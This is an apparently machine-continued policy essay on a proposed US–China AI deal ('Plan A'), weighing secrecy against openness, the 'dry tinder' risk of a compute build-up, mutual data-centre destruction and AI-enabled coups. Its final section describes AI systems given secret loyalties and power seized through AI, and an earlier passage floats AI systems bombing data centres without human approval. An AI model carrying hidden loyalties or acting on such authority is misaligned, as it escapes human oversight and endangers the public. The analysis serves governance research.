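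In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy because, within a few years, breakthroughs in method will matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. In his view, companies were protecting these breakthroughs so poorly that a spy could pick them up at parties in San Francisco. If methods improve threefold each year, two years of discoveries are worth about ten times the compute, and four years about a hundred times. His claim is therefore plausible for an unrestricted race. It is much weaker under a regime that holds the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, because matching a hundredfold advantage in compute would then take more than 11 years of discoveries.

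Openness seems the better choice for a joint project that can restrain algorithmic progress and has a large advantage in chips. If it has neither, publication could hand its lead to the covert project. Total transparency might also discourage companies from testing for bad behaviour, since they could not hide embarrassing results.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A's large stock of chips protects it from a hidden rival but might make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. The plan holds back software while data centres multiply, which he compares to a city keeping out a fire while filling its streets with dry wood.

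In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. According to Davidson, Plan A estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Many more countries and companies could start one, and they could immediately use all the methods that companies had published but regulators had banned.

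The objection depends on the same exponent as the argument that a hidden rival would be slow. The table shows both effects for a climb that would take a leading company one year in 2030.

| Exponent | Hidden rival with 30 times less compute | After a breakdown in 2033 | After a breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 years | 8 weeks | 9 days |
| 0.7 | 11 years | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 0.78 | 14 years | 10 days | 7 hours |

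If compute matters a great deal, a covert project is nearly hopeless, but a collapse of the deal is very dangerous because it leaves little time to react. A weaker effect would allow more time but make a covert project a more serious rival. Supporters of Plan A cannot assume a high exponent when dismissing covert projects without also applying it to their own data centres. The shortest times are hard to believe, since some experiments and training runs cannot shrink from months to minutes however many chips are available, but even two months would leave governments very little time to respond.

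Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop unless the other side kept sending permission to continue. Davidson doubts that this would work, because a violator might finish, or copy its results elsewhere, before anyone noticed. Even if China noticed an American violation in time, it might not want to carry out the threat. Under the plan, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost their data centres and fell back on the older chips they had kept in storage. Destroying the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips would also wreck much of the world economy.

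Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could be given the power to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then be catastrophic, and even equipment that complies with the rules fails checks fairly often.

His other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be much less compute to misuse. Governments could also add chips later if they changed their minds, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be hard. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion guesses that heavy restrictions on the chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

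The drawback is that advances could leak, so this version would need much more secrecy than Plan A. Davidson would favour methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any chips a covert project might have. He thinks progress through compute is probably safer, because large models can reason in readable text while more efficient ones might not. He still leans towards starting with software, but is not sure which approach is better. A government that feared the deal collapsing more than it feared a hidden project would have good reason to share his preference.

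Davidson still worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in both chips and methods. If the deal then failed, China's industrial strength might let it win the race that followed. But he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Who would control the winner

A long lead would also leave few outsiders able to resist the joint project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems.

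A merged laboratory would carry a particular risk of concentrating power, because nobody else would have a comparable system. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports mergers, but it covers only accidents and assumes every success is equally good for the winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a superintelligence under full human control would threaten democracy in the country that built it, because whoever directed it would have so much power there. A race makes this threat worse by encouraging haste and secrecy.

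An international staff would provide some protection, because officials from one country would have reason to expose a plot by officials from another. Linked projects would provide more, since several companies and at least two governments would each have advanced AI. Total transparency would make it difficult to hide secret loyalties in a model, because outsiders could examine how companies trained it. Transparency would fail only if the American and Chinese governments worked together to keep a secret from everyone else.

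These protections would slow a joint project somewhat. It could probably keep them and still stay ahead of a hidden rival with a thirtieth of its chips, but competition from an excluded great power would put it under pressure to give them up.
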